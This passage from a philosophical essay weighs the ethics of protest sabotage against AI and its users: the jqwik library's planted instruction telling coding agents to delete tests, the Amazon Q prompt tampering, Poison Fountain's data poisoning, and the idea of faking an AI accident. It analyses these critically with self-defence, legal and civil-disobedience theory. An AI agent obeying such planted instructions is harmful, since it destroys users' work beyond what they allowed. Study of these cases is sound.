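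Their own proposal also involves deliberate harm. They suggest letting rapid automation put many people out of work, and using the resulting anger to win a ban on advanced AI research. In the short run, this might even mean supporting policies that speed up automation. They admit that the plan is "ethically dubious", but think it better than leveraging accidents, partly because most people already accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that it might backfire if the public learned that some campaigners against automation had allies who were speeding it up.

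The critics and the people they criticize both see some use in harm that alerts people to danger, but they disagree about which harms are useful and how much anyone may contribute to them. None of them defends damaging a stranger's work to teach a lesson.

### Could a small failure make people complacent?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues against deliberately causing AI failures. He compares them to vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened form of a disease so that it can fight off the real one. Similarly, people who see a small AI failure and get over it might worry less about the next alarm.

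William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 to explain a similar effect in persuasion, in which people who have met a weak version of an argument become harder to persuade with a strong one. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), Banas and Rains combined the results of many studies in 2010 and found that the effect is robust and extends to arguments the original exposure hadn't covered. If accidents work in the same way, a small failure of one kind could weaken people's response to warnings about quite different failures.

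The paper itself uses the theory to argue almost the opposite, that people need to experience AI's failures for themselves because learning facts about them isn't enough. On this view, a small failure protects people against trusting AI too much, which is what a saboteur with a safety motive hopes to achieve.

Whether a failure makes someone more careful or more complacent probably depends on what they conclude from it. A teacher can choose an example and explain what it means. But a programmer who loses some tests to a planted instruction, and restores them from version control ten minutes later, has in effect met a weak argument that agents are dangerous and seen it fail. McGuire's theory is about arguments rather than accidents, so this is only an analogy, but it poses a problem for people who defend bounded harm. Small, reversible damage is easier to excuse, but if the analogy holds,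 it is also more likely to make people resist later warnings.

More invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that a real accident is coming, that it has a 20% chance of changing practice in time to prevent the same 10,000 lost days, and that no harmless protest would help. Sabotage with its own 5% chance of changing practice raises the overall chance to 24%. That increase prevents 400 lost days on average, more than the sabotage's harm of 250 days. But if the sabotage also makes people complacent, so that the later accident has only a 17% chance of changing practice, the overall chance is about 21%. The sabotage then prevents only 115 lost days on average, so it fails the test.

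### What if people misread the warning?

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure, or none. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Biosecurity experts had long worried about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or virulent. Researchers still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. In August 2025, gain-of-function research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, even though one might have expected the mere possibility of such a leak to end the riskiest experiments.

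People can also use a shock for some other purpose. According to the page, the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI for defense. The page advises people to prepare now for any warnings that come, rather than hope for a minor catastrophe.

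Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more hopeful about accidents, but they too think that only certain kinds would lead to a ban. The accident has to be big enough, AI has to be clearly the cause, and a repeat has to be hard to prevent by adjusting the system. Even great harm may not be enough. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, but governments have not banned cars, or polluting devices in general.

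Sabotage does badly by these standards. It has a human culprit, so the most obvious lesson is to stop people from doing it again. After the jqwik release, programmers spent much of their time arguing about Link's conduct. A saboteur could try to avoid this by concealing the human cause, and Cappelen and colleagues mention, without recommending it, that people who wanted a ban might fake an AI accident. Anyone who did so would be deceiving the people they claimed to be warning, and would damage the case for safety if the truth came out.

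However, people do sometimes learn from accidents. A fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this case with that of AI companies, which don't yet have a comparable way to find out why a model behaved strangely.

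A careless deployment is usually easier to investigate than a strange model. If an agent with too much access deletes a folder, the team may find in its log what it read just before, and they can reduce its access without understanding how the model works. People are therefore less likely to misread a failure here than in the disasters the philosophers discuss.

A saboteur might add that they can explain a planned failure, while people may have to guess at the cause of an accident. The Amazon Q case partly supports this. The intruder explained the break-in to reporters, and Amazon fixed the weakness behind it, but the fix did little to teach the extension's users how to run an agent safely.

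But explanations work just as well for failures that hurt nobody. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban, and note that the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 greatly affected the building of American reactors although it injured no one. A team that watches its agent obey a harmless instruction from a stranger has the same log to read and the same permissions to fix as a team that has lost a week's work. The team that lost the work may take the failure more seriously, and this extra attention is the only benefit of the damage. The gap between p1 and p0 in the inequality represents this benefit, and it has to be large enough to outweigh all of the harm and the backlash.

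## Who bears the harm, and have they lost their protection against it?

The inequality gives a lost working day the same weight whoever loses it, but most people think it matters whether that person was the one taking the risks. Philosophers who write about self-defence offer an explanation. They commonly justify harming someone without consent in one of two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021).

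A lesser-evil justification applies when the victim still has a right against the harm, but the good is important enough to override that right. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. Since the workman keeps his right to life, diverting the trolley is justified only if the good is much larger than the harm. Many people think the victims of such choices have a claim to compensation.

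A liability justification applies when a person is morally liable to a harm, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost their right against that particular harm in the circumstances. For example, someone who is trying to commit murder has no valid complaint if the intended victim injures them to stay alive, and no claim to compensation afterwards.

So sabotage that harms people who aren't liable has to prevent more harm than it causes by some margin. In the earlier invented example, the sabotage prevented an expected loss of 500 working days but caused 200 days of direct harm and 50 days of backlash. Suppose that a day lost by someone who isn't liable counts five times as much as a day lost by someone who is. If all the direct harm falls on liable people, the total is 250 and the act passes. If half of it falls on others, the total is 100 + 500 + 50, or 650, and the act fails.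 It fails whenever more than about 31% of the direct harm falls on people who aren't liable. The weight of five comes from the trolley case, and philosophers haven't agreed on a figure. With a weight of two, this act would pass no matter whom it harmed.

A saboteur would also owe compensation to the people who weren't liable, but it is hard to compensate strangers who may never find out why their files disappeared.

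### How people lose their protection

Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), asks what people must have done to be liable to be killed in defence of someone else, meaning that killing them would not wrong them. He writes about killing to keep things simple, but says much of his account applies to lesser harms. In his view, people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others and had no objective justification for the action that created the threat.

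McMahan argues that people can be liable to harm, meaning that they have lost their protection against it, without being blameworthy. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that this carried a small risk to others. In a second case, a villain has secretly connected a man's phone to a bomb, so that if the man makes a call, he will kill someone. McMahan thinks this man isn't liable, because making a call is not the kind of activity that endangers people. Other philosophers, including Kimberly Ferzan, think that only blameworthy people are liable, which would protect the driver too.

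Someone who gives an agent access to customers' bank details and leaves it unattended has a weaker claim against being harmed than the driver, who took every precaution. Someone whose agent can reach only their own test files may be foolish, but they aren't liable to defensive harm, because they threaten nobody else. A saboteur who deletes those files for the user's own good is overruling a decision about a risk the user was entitled to take.

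McMahan also distinguishes being liable to a harm from deserving it. Only desert gives a reason to inflict the harm even when nobody needs to suffer. Some of the people who enjoyed the thought of careless programmers losing their work seem to have believed the programmers deserved it, but it is hard to see why trusting a tool too much would make someone deserve to lose a week's work.

### Limits that apply even to the liable

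People who are liable to defensive harm keep some protection against it. The harm has to be necessary, which roughly means the defender must choose the least harmful option with a good enough chance of working. It also has to be proportionate. For example, a woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, even if she has no other way to avoid the slap. McMahan allows much less harm to fall on anyone else than on a liable person. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he describes a victim who can either break a threatener's arm or do a smaller harm to an innocent bystander, and says the victim should break the arm.

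Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues that a harm counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. Suppose an AI agent is about to email customer records to a stranger, and a colleague averts the threat by shutting the agent down, though its owner loses an afternoon's work. Deleting the owner's tests would not have been defensive, because it would not have kept the records safe.

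A saboteur could answer that the deletion averts later threats, because the owner learns from it and restricts the agent. But if a harmless message would have taught the same lesson, the deletion was unnecessary. McMahan holds that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, so the deletion would then wrong even a careless owner. On Frowe's account, the owner might be liable anyway if the deletion was a proportionate means of averting a threat, but the saboteur would still have acted wrongly by choosing it over the message.

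Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, applies similar limits to environmental protest. Manson thinks activists may sometimes damage property to protect people, much as a person may destroy an attacker's weapon. In 2016, five activists warned the operators of four pipelines carrying oil into the United States, then closed the emergency valves. Manson considers this a strong case because it stopped the oil itself and did almost no damage. By contrast, the activists who threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* protected nothing and could only hope for attention. The jqwik line is more like the soup protest, because deleting a library's tests wouldn't have stopped an agent from doing anything dangerous.

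### Vendors, employers, users and bystanders

Farsight's *The ethics of ecological sabotage* points out that property can't be guilty of anything, so when a protester targets it, the question of liability concerns its owner. With AI, the owners of the targeted files are often not the people most responsible for the risk.

Cheong and colleagues identify at least four parties whose freedom protestware can affect: a library's users, its maintainer, its other contributors, and the wider open-source community. Users may have to work through a weekend to repair their software, and contributors may see a project they helped build become a protest they had no say in. They borrow four principles from medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and find that only benign protestware can satisfy the principle of avoiding harm. On justice, they note that a maintainer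 who wants to get even with large corporations may do disproportionate harm to other users.

When people use AI carelessly, the AI vendor may bear the most responsibility. In one of McMahan's examples, an official invents bad legal arguments that allow interrogators to torture an innocent woman. The official is liable, even though someone else does the torturing. A vendor is similarly responsible, though for far smaller harms, if it knows its agent is easy to mislead and still encourages customers to leave it unsupervised. But when planted instructions like jqwik's delete files, the customer loses the work, while the vendor may suffer some bad publicity.

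An employer who makes staff use an agent, and gives them no time to check its output, is more responsible than the staff are. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) discusses people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to deserve blame, including people who act under duress. Fear of a bad performance review is milder than the duress philosophers usually discuss, but it also reduces the staff's blame. McMahan thinks that if several people are responsible for a threat and can't divide the harm of averting it, the most responsible should bear all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. Here that would be the employer. But although the company probably owns the deleted code, the employee spends the evening restoring it and explaining to a manager what went wrong.

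The careless user who chose the agent, read the warnings and ignored them is the person most likely to have lost their protection against the harm. Even this user has lost it only if the agent endangers other people, and the size of that danger limits how much harm they can be made to bear.

Downstream users, if they pose a threat at all, are usually in the position of the man with the phone. Someone whose project included jqwik only because another package depended on it had no reason to think running tests could be dangerous. A customer waiting for that project's next release may never have used AI. Neither has done anything to lose protection, so a saboteur can justify harming them only as a lesser evil. Text in shared software reaches all these people in the same form, and its author can't check who they are.

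### Teaching by example

The loss of one programmer's tests will rarely prevent a disaster on its own, so the argument from prevention depends on using some people's losses to teach others.

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Using people isn't wrong in itself; diners, for example, use waiters to get food. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, using someone involves doing something to them to achieve a goal, and intending their presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't use the spectator, who was only in the way. A saboteur who needs someone to lose files so that others will take notice does use that person.

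It is harder to say when using someone becomes wrong. One suggestion is that it is wrong to keep people from choosing whether to contribute to the goal, as a hidden instruction does. But suppose lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because he seems to know the way. He didn't choose to help them, yet they don't seem to have wronged him, plausibly because he has no right to decide who walks behind him. Programmers do have a right to decide what happens to their files, unless they have lost it, so the objection to using people is strongest when the victims aren't liable.

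The objection to using people may have some force even when they are liable to harm. McMahan has suggested that people can be liable to more harm when harming them stops a threat they pose to others than when it makes use of them. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) thought that harming people by involving them in one's plans is especially hard to justify because it presumes that they are "available for one's purposes".

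Courts also make examples of people, as a defender could point out, but only after finding that a particular defendant broke a known rule and letting that defendant answer the charge. Someone who plants an instruction in a library doesn't even know the names of the people it will affect.

### Is it self-defence against exploitation?

Link called the jqwik line self-defence. If AI companies wronged programmers by training models on their work without asking, the companies are the obvious target for that defence. To justify harming their customers, an author has to show that the customers share responsibility for the wrong.

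The best argument that subscribers have lost their protection against the harm is that they pay for the AI. Each subscription is a tiny part of a vendor's income, but small contributions can matter. In an example from the literature on self-defence, a villain holds someone down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a share in a reward. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet the victim may apparently kill a helper if that is the only way to escape.

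The helpers, however, know that they are helping to drown someone, and harming one of them saves the victim. Most people who use a coding agent aren't trying to exploit anybody, and many believe that the training was fair. More importantly, deleting their tests doesn't remove an author's work from a model or stop a company from collecting more. Without an effect like that, deleting the tests is retaliation against people who are only marginally involved in the dispute.

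People don't wrong a library's author by using the library as its licence allows, even if the author thinks that letting an agent use it is itself exploitation.

### Warnings and software "as is"

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful harm permissible, and there are two reasons to think that jqwik's users consented. The release notes discouraged them from using jqwik with coding agents, and under its licence users accept the software "as is" and are responsible for the risks, including data loss. The maintainer of node-ipc made a similar argument for a later, harmless protest module, telling people who disliked it to stay with a version whose code they had reviewed.

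People who accept a risk of faults haven't agreed to let someone cause one on purpose. A person who buys an old ladder "as is" accepts that a rung may break, but would rightly be angry if the seller had sawn through it. The law reflects this distinction. Under the German Civil Code, people can't exclude liability in advance for harm they cause intentionally, and American courts generally refuse to enforce waivers of that liability.

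A specific warning would be better evidence of consent. If Link had told users plainly that the new version would order their agents to delete their tests, and a programmer had run an agent with it anyway, that programmer would have little reason to complain about losing the tests. But the programmer couldn't consent for colleagues who worked on the same files. And a warning clear enough to make consent genuine would persuade most people not to use the new version, so very few would learn from being harmed.

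### Did the user cause the damage?

Some defenders say that the user is the one who causes the damage, because jqwik only printed a sentence.

Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone directly than to enable someone else to do it. If a gunman threatens to kill me unless I reveal the code to a safe that holds his gun, and I give in, he still decides whether to shoot anyone. That makes my part easier to excuse. A planted instruction is different because only its author chooses to have the files deleted. The user doesn't know the instruction exists, and few people would hold an agent morally responsible for obeying it.

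In cases about physical traps, courts have considered whether a victim's own fault excuses the person who intended the harm. The victims in these cases had often done something much worse than leave a program unsupervised.

### A shotgun in an empty farmhouse

The Iowa Supreme Court case *Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned an old, unoccupied farmhouse that Bertha Briney had inherited in 1957. For ten years, intruders broke its windows and stole household items. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they rigged a shotgun in a bedroom to fire when someone opened the door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun.

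A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station worker, broke in with a friend to steal old bottles and fruit jars. The gun blew away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages.

The state's highest court upheld the verdict. It agreed that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure someone, unless the intruder also threatens people. Katko's own crime didn't change this. The court relied on a legal treatise's rule that owners can't use a device to do what they would have no right to do in person, and that giving notice of the device doesn't create that right. It did not rule on whether punitive damages were proper in such a case, because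 the Brineys raised the point too late. One judge dissented, partly because the jury had never clearly decided whether the couple meant to hurt intruders or only frighten them.

The Brineys resemble the protesters in some ways. Edward Briney said he set the trap "because I was mad and tired of being tormented", and lowering the gun was an attempt to limit the harm. The trap would also fire no matter who the visitor was. In an older Virginia case that the court cited, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who had opened an unlocked door.

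But the ruling rests on the special value of life and limb, and damaging files doesn't in itself injure anyone. Iowa later made it a crime to set such a trap, and the offence in the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) covers only devices that can cause serious injury. *Katko* therefore doesn't show that a trap that damages only property is always unlawful, let alone always wrong. The ruling would apply more closely if the files ran a medical device, for example, and the developer of a widely used package can't rule that out.

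The saboteur's position is worse than the Brineys' in other ways too. The Brineys were guarding their own house against a burglar, whereas people who download an open-source library have the author's permission to use it, and the damage happens on their own computers.

The rule against doing by device what one couldn't do in person also makes sense for property. A stranger's use of a coding agent gave Link no right to delete their tests at their own keyboard. It is hard to see how he could gain that right by getting the stranger's agent to do it.

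### The law on damaging data

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and damage includes making data unavailable or less reliable. The offence is generally a felony if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year or damages ten or more computers. Victims can also sue in some circumstances, most often when their losses reach $5,000.

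Germany's Criminal Code punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, alters or ruins data with up to two years in prison or a fine. Seriously interfering with data processing that matters greatly to someone else is computer sabotage, punishable by up to three years, or five if the target is a business or public authority. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff explains that German law treats a defender's harm to an aggressor as self-defence, but harm to bystanders falls under a separate rule about emergencies. To use the more generous self-defence rule, a saboteur would have to persuade a court that someone running a coding agent was attacking them.

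These laws fit the Amazon Q intruder fairly easily, since the intruder had no right to change the product. Text that harms people only if an AI system follows it is a harder case, and no court appears to have decided one. The American statute mentions information and commands, so a printed sentence might qualify. But the defence could argue that the user authorized the deletion by giving the agent permission to delete files, and a prosecutor would reply that the user never gave the text's author that permission. A German court would have to decide whether publishing a sentence counts as deleting data when the victim's own software acts on it. It may also be unclear which country's law applies, a problem that Cheong and colleagues raise for protestware generally.

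Proving intent would also be difficult. An author could claim to have expected every competent agent to refuse, or to have wanted only to start an argument. Both countries punish attempts, so an author could be prosecuted even if no agent obeyed, but the prosecutor would then have to prove intent without any deleted files as evidence.

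## Does the defence of civil disobedience cover it?

Even if a court convicted someone of protest sabotage, the act might still have been right, because people have sometimes done right by breaking the law. In 1961 the Freedom Riders, who were Black and white activists, travelled by bus through the American South to defy its segregation rules. Mobs beat them and firebombed one of their buses. As Delmas recounts in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested nearly a hundred protesters, who refused to pay $200 fines and were sentenced to ninety days in jail. That November a federal order effectively ended segregation in interstate travel.

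Some writers place protest against AI in this tradition. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares data poisoning both to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. These precedents are very different. Parks broke a rule in front of the people who enforced it, and the police arrested her. The hotel workers presumably hoped to stay unknown, and the harm fell on guests.

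### What Rawls asked of lawbreakers

The best-known account of civil disobedience is by the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. People who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system while objecting to part of it. Rawls was writing about a nearly just society, where a minority can hope to persuade the majority.

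These conditions fit together because Rawls saw civil disobedience as a kind of speech, and secrecy or violence would obscure its message. Protesters needn't break the law they oppose. People who occupy a government building to protest against a war, for example, usually don't object to the law on trespass.

An act can meet this definition and still be wrong. Rawls thought a justified act also had to oppose a serious, long-standing injustice that people could recognize from principles they already shared. It had to be a last resort, though protesters could stop petitioning once the majority had proved immovable or apathetic. Minorities with similar grievances had to coordinate so their combined lawbreaking didn't destabilize society.

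Careless use of AI does not fit this theory well, because Rawls had in mind wrongs like racial segregation and considered even economic inequality too disputed to justify civil disobedience. Ronald Dworkin objected to anti-nuclear protest on similar grounds, because it was based on judgments about policy rather than basic principles of justice. Robert Goodin replied that the distinction between justice and policy is weak. Someone who sabotages AI to promote safety is in much the same position as the anti-nuclear protesters, since both object to a risk. Goodin's reply seems right where the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, but it doesn't help to justify sabotage against someone who was endangering only their own files.

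### How Brownlee and Delmas loosen the conditions

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee has a much broader definition, which Delmas quotes in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* (2018). She defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of law, based on "steadfast personal commitment", that communicates condemnation of a law or policy to a suitable audience. It does not have to be public or non-violent. Brownlee therefore counts Edward Snowden as a civil disobedient. He secretly copied American surveillance documents, leaked them to journalists, and then came forward and defended his actions.

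Brownlee still requires protesters to try to persuade their opponents, which rules out coercing them. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) argues that the law should sometimes excuse non-violent climate activists, partly because they are "willing to be seen and to bear the risks" of acting on their convictions.

Candice Delmas keeps a fairly narrow definition of civil disobedience (public, non-evasive, non-violent and broadly respectful) but argues that uncivil disobedience can be right too. Uncivil acts include those that are covert, anonymous, destructive or deliberately offensive. Her examples include the British suffragettes who smashed shop windows and the followers of French activist José Bové who destroy genetically modified crops.

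Delmas builds her defence from principles that other philosophers use to explain why people should obey the law, such as fairness. If people should do their share in a fair system of cooperation, they also have reason to resist a system that exploits some of its members, and in some circumstances covert or destructive resistance may serve justice as well as the civil kind. This argument requires an injustice to resist, so it is a better fit for someone who thinks AI companies exploit other people's work than for someone who thinks programmers give their agents too much access.

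### Hackers and pipelines

Philosophers have already applied these ideas to hacktivism, the unauthorized use of computers for a political or moral cause. In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, Himma describes hackers who defend harmless break-ins by arguing that they teach people about technology and so help make the internet more secure. The Amazon Q intruder offered much the same defence. Under Himma's own strict test, hacktivists must not damage innocent third parties, must be prepared to accept responsibility, and must have a plausible and well-supported political agenda.

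Delmas thinks tests of this kind are unfair to hackers, because there is no lawful online equivalent of protesting outside a company's headquarters. Protesting on a personal blog is, in her view, like shouting from one's living room. But she doesn't conclude that hacktivism is generally justified, or even that most of it is civil disobedience. She classes some of it as vigilantism, in which people who don't answer to the state set out to punish or control wrongdoers. She thinks vigilantism is usually wrong, but may be defensible if it endangers nobody in particular, hits a legitimate target, and deals with something the authorities are likely to ignore.

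Delmas cautiously approves of Operation Payback, in which the hacker collective Anonymous flooded the websites of companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks. She says it put nobody at risk of harm and destroyed no data. That may be too generous, since she also says that Anonymous launches some of its attacks from strangers' computers that it has infected with malware. She condemns the hackers who exposed the customers of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, supposedly to reveal its weak privacy protections. She writes that exposing a security flaw may be a worthy goal, but publishing the customers' details did nothing to serve it.

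A parallel debate concerns ecotage, the sabotage of property to protect the environment. Vanderheiden, in *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, rejects the charge that it is terrorism but accepts that it has moral limits. One argument for ecotage is that all protest movements impose burdens on people who didn't agree to them, and that this is fair because everyone should share the burden of tackling injustice. *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* extends this reasoning to sabotage, and holds that some of it can be morally better than civil protest. For example, a road blockade delays every driver in the queue, whereas damage to a polluter's equipment mainly harms the polluter. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues instead that some ecotage counts as defending other people.

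Saboteurs can be criticised for imposing their view on everyone else without winning a vote or persuading anybody. Some critics call even civil disobedience a kind of political blackmail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the charge is stronger against an act that can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Manson, who defends some environmental sabotage, admits that it is particularly hard to justify because it appears to bypass democratic means. Justice Everywhere's *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* goes further and concludes that most uncivil climate resistance is wrong. *Not just war* (2026) argues that the leading version of just war theory can't justify violent climate protest, despite suggestions that the theory might help.

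The democratic objection is especially strong against sabotage through software. Cheong and colleagues point out that traditional protests usually need large numbers of people to be effective, whereas one programmer can spread a protest around the world with a small change to a popular package. That change has the same effect however many people agree with the programmer, so its reach isn't evidence of public opinion in the way that a large march is. The fairness argument does little to justify jqwik's sabotage either, since the harm would have fallen on whoever happened to run an agent that obeyed.

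Research on AI has only begun to deal with this. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. They distinguish such demands from "algorithmic resistance", which means evading or subverting a system. They say this resistance doesn't usually create a relationship in which the powerful have to explain themselves.

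### The three cases, condition by condition

| Condition | jqwik | Amazon Q | Poison Fountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | Undecided | Almost certainly | Undecided |
| Conscientious | Yes | Claimed, but hard to check | Apparently |
| Non-violent | Doubtful | Depends on whether the error was deliberate | Doubtful |
| Aimed at law or policy | No, at users of agents | No, at a company | No, at AI models |
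| Last resort | No | No sign of it | Doubtful |
| Public | In part | No | In part |
| Accepts legal consequences | Largely | Not so far | No sign of it |

Civil disobedience has to break a law. If Link broke none, the jqwik case wasn't civil disobedience, but that wouldn't make it harmless. The same is true of website owners who send Poison Fountain's faulty material to crawlers from their own servers. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more damage than minor vandalism.

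Link has the best claim to be conscientious. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) summarizes his published position that generative AI is unethical and that a project is entitled to oppose it. His later version, which only told agents not to use the library, resembles conscientious objection, the refusal to take part in something one believes is wrong. His earlier order to delete other people's work went beyond such a refusal. The Amazon Q intruder may also have been sincere, but has offered no comparable record of their views.

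Philosophers disagree about whether damaging property is violent. Many say it always is, and Delmas treats it as a category of its own. Others accept minor damage with a clear connection to the message, such as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Deleting jqwik tests has no such connection, because Link didn't object to the tests. Poison Fountain has a clearer connection because it targets the models themselves, but the aim stated on its website, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", doesn't suggest that the damage would be minor. If the Amazon Q intruder broke the prompt on purpose, no files were in danger, but calling the act peaceful would be as odd as calling it peaceful to plant a fake bomb.

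None of the three asked for a change in the law. According to Futurism, a member of Poison Fountain told The Register that AI is now too widespread for anyone to stop, and that "What's left is weapons". The closest precedent may be tree-spiking, which activists use mainly to stop trees from being felled, though it also carries a message.

Lawful methods have also sometimes worked. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-level exams, local campaigns blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri, and protests by Google's staff ended its contracts for Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Pi and colleagues, who cite these examples, also found that victories are often partial or reversible and that institutions have many ways to avoid blame. These findings give protesters reason to be impatient, but they fall well short of showing that breaking the law is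 a last resort. Nothing in the public record shows that the Amazon Q intruder tried to report the weakness first.

Rawls's demand for coordination matters more for software than for street protest. Cheong and colleagues ask what would happen if all 2,215,398 packages in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, contained protest code. One project may use hundreds of packages, whose developers care about hundreds of different causes. If Link may plant a destructive instruction for his cause, it's hard to say why other developers may not do the same for theirs.

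### Open code with a hidden effect

Publicity can mean acting openly, using one's own name, giving advance warning, taking responsibility afterwards, or appealing to principles that the public shares. Link used his name and took responsibility, and the released file matched the published source.

But Rawls wanted civil disobedience to be public so that it would communicate something, and by that standard the act was barely public. People at a whites-only lunch counter could see who was sitting there and could hardly mistake the reason. If jqwik had worked as written, its victims would have seen some files disappear, and they could have found out why only by looking in the public source code afterwards.

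Critics of Rawls excuse protesters from giving advance notice, since anti-nuclear activists who announced a trespass would find the police waiting at the fence. Link could reply that a plain warning would likewise have defeated the purpose, but the exemption is meant to let protesters surprise the authorities. It doesn't cover hiding a risk to someone's property from its owner, who has no power to stop a protest and just wants to keep their files.

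Poison Fountain has a public website and a Reddit forum. Zhang and colleagues found that a few developers on the forum maintain the service, while most participants promote, discuss or question it. The campaign is open, but the poisoning itself is covert, because poisoned text is of little use if an AI company can recognize it.

### Can an anonymous person accept responsibility?

An anonymous person can claim an act and explain it, as the Amazon Q intruder did to 404 Media, and a username lets the public link their statements. But the intruder can't answer for the act while hidden, because nobody can question them in court, punish them or make them pay for the damage.

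People can answer for an act without welcoming punishment. Delmas holds that civil disobedients must submit to arrest and prosecution, but may plead not guilty, defend what they did and complain about the sentence. So Link wasn't evading anything by speaking to a lawyer before he spoke to the press, and he came close to inviting legal action when he told critics to sue him.

Some philosophers think it unreasonable to expect even this much when the penalties are severe. Aaron Swartz, an activist who downloaded millions of academic articles, faced up to 35 years in prison, and Jeremy Hammond received ten for hacking a private intelligence firm and leaking its documents. Penalties like these are a good reason not to condemn someone for hiding, but a person who hides still hasn't accepted responsibility. The intruder could still come forward, as Snowden did. So could the people behind Poison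 Fountain, though some of them reportedly work for major American AI companies and would risk losing their jobs.

### Protest against a company

Rawls's theory may not apply here, because he wrote about disobeying governments. A state makes rules for everyone and claims a right to obedience, so citizens who disobey need a special defence. Amazon has no such claim on the public, so people need no special defence for ignoring its wishes. The intruder has to defend the more ordinary act of tampering with a business's product and putting its customers at risk.

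Many philosophers nevertheless accept civil disobedience against private targets, including banks, health insurers, factory farms and private universities. The lunch-counter sit-ins took place in shops. Extending the defence to private targets makes most sense where a company has something like a government's power over people who can't easily avoid it. A developer that trains its models on everyone's published work, without asking, arguably makes a decision for people who can't avoid it by switching to another company. This supports protest against the largest AI companies, but not sabotage of a programmer who runs a coding agent, because that programmer has no power over Link.

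The Amazon Q intruder did expose something about a powerful company's conduct. According to SC Media, the intruder's stated plan was to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up to their bad security". The journalist Kevin McLaughlin concluded that, if that was the plan, Amazon's cloud business failed the test. That is fair, because its first notice was misleading. It is still uncomfortable that the intruder demanded openness from Amazon while using a username instead of a real name.

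The intruder could have protested publicly online, because Amazon kept the code on a public site where anyone could raise a complaint. Link had his own project page, read by exactly the people he wanted to reach.

### When an act fails the test

On Himma's approach, hacktivism that fails the test of civil disobedience is unjustified computer crime. Delmas offers a good counterexample. When Egypt cut off the internet in January 2011, the hacker group Telecomix set up dial-up connections through European servers and faxed the numbers to Egyptian offices, universities and coffee shops. She classes this as humanitarian aid, and whether it broke Egyptian law hardly matters, since it helped people in need.

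An act that destroys things needs a stronger defence. Manson would require a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality, necessity, and discrimination, which means harming only legitimate targets. The jqwik line fails on necessity, given Batllet's harmless alternative, and on discrimination, because it would have harmed anyone whose agent obeyed it.

Delmas's conditions for leaking government secrets fit the Amazon Q intruder more closely. A leaker must expose serious wrongdoing or something else the public ought to know, take care to limit the harm, and try lawful channels first. The weakness was arguably worth exposing, since so many people had installed the extension. Whether the intruder took care to limit the harm depends on whether the syntax error that broke the prompt was deliberate. But there is no evidence that they tried lawful channels first, and unless they did,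 the defence fails even if the error was deliberate.

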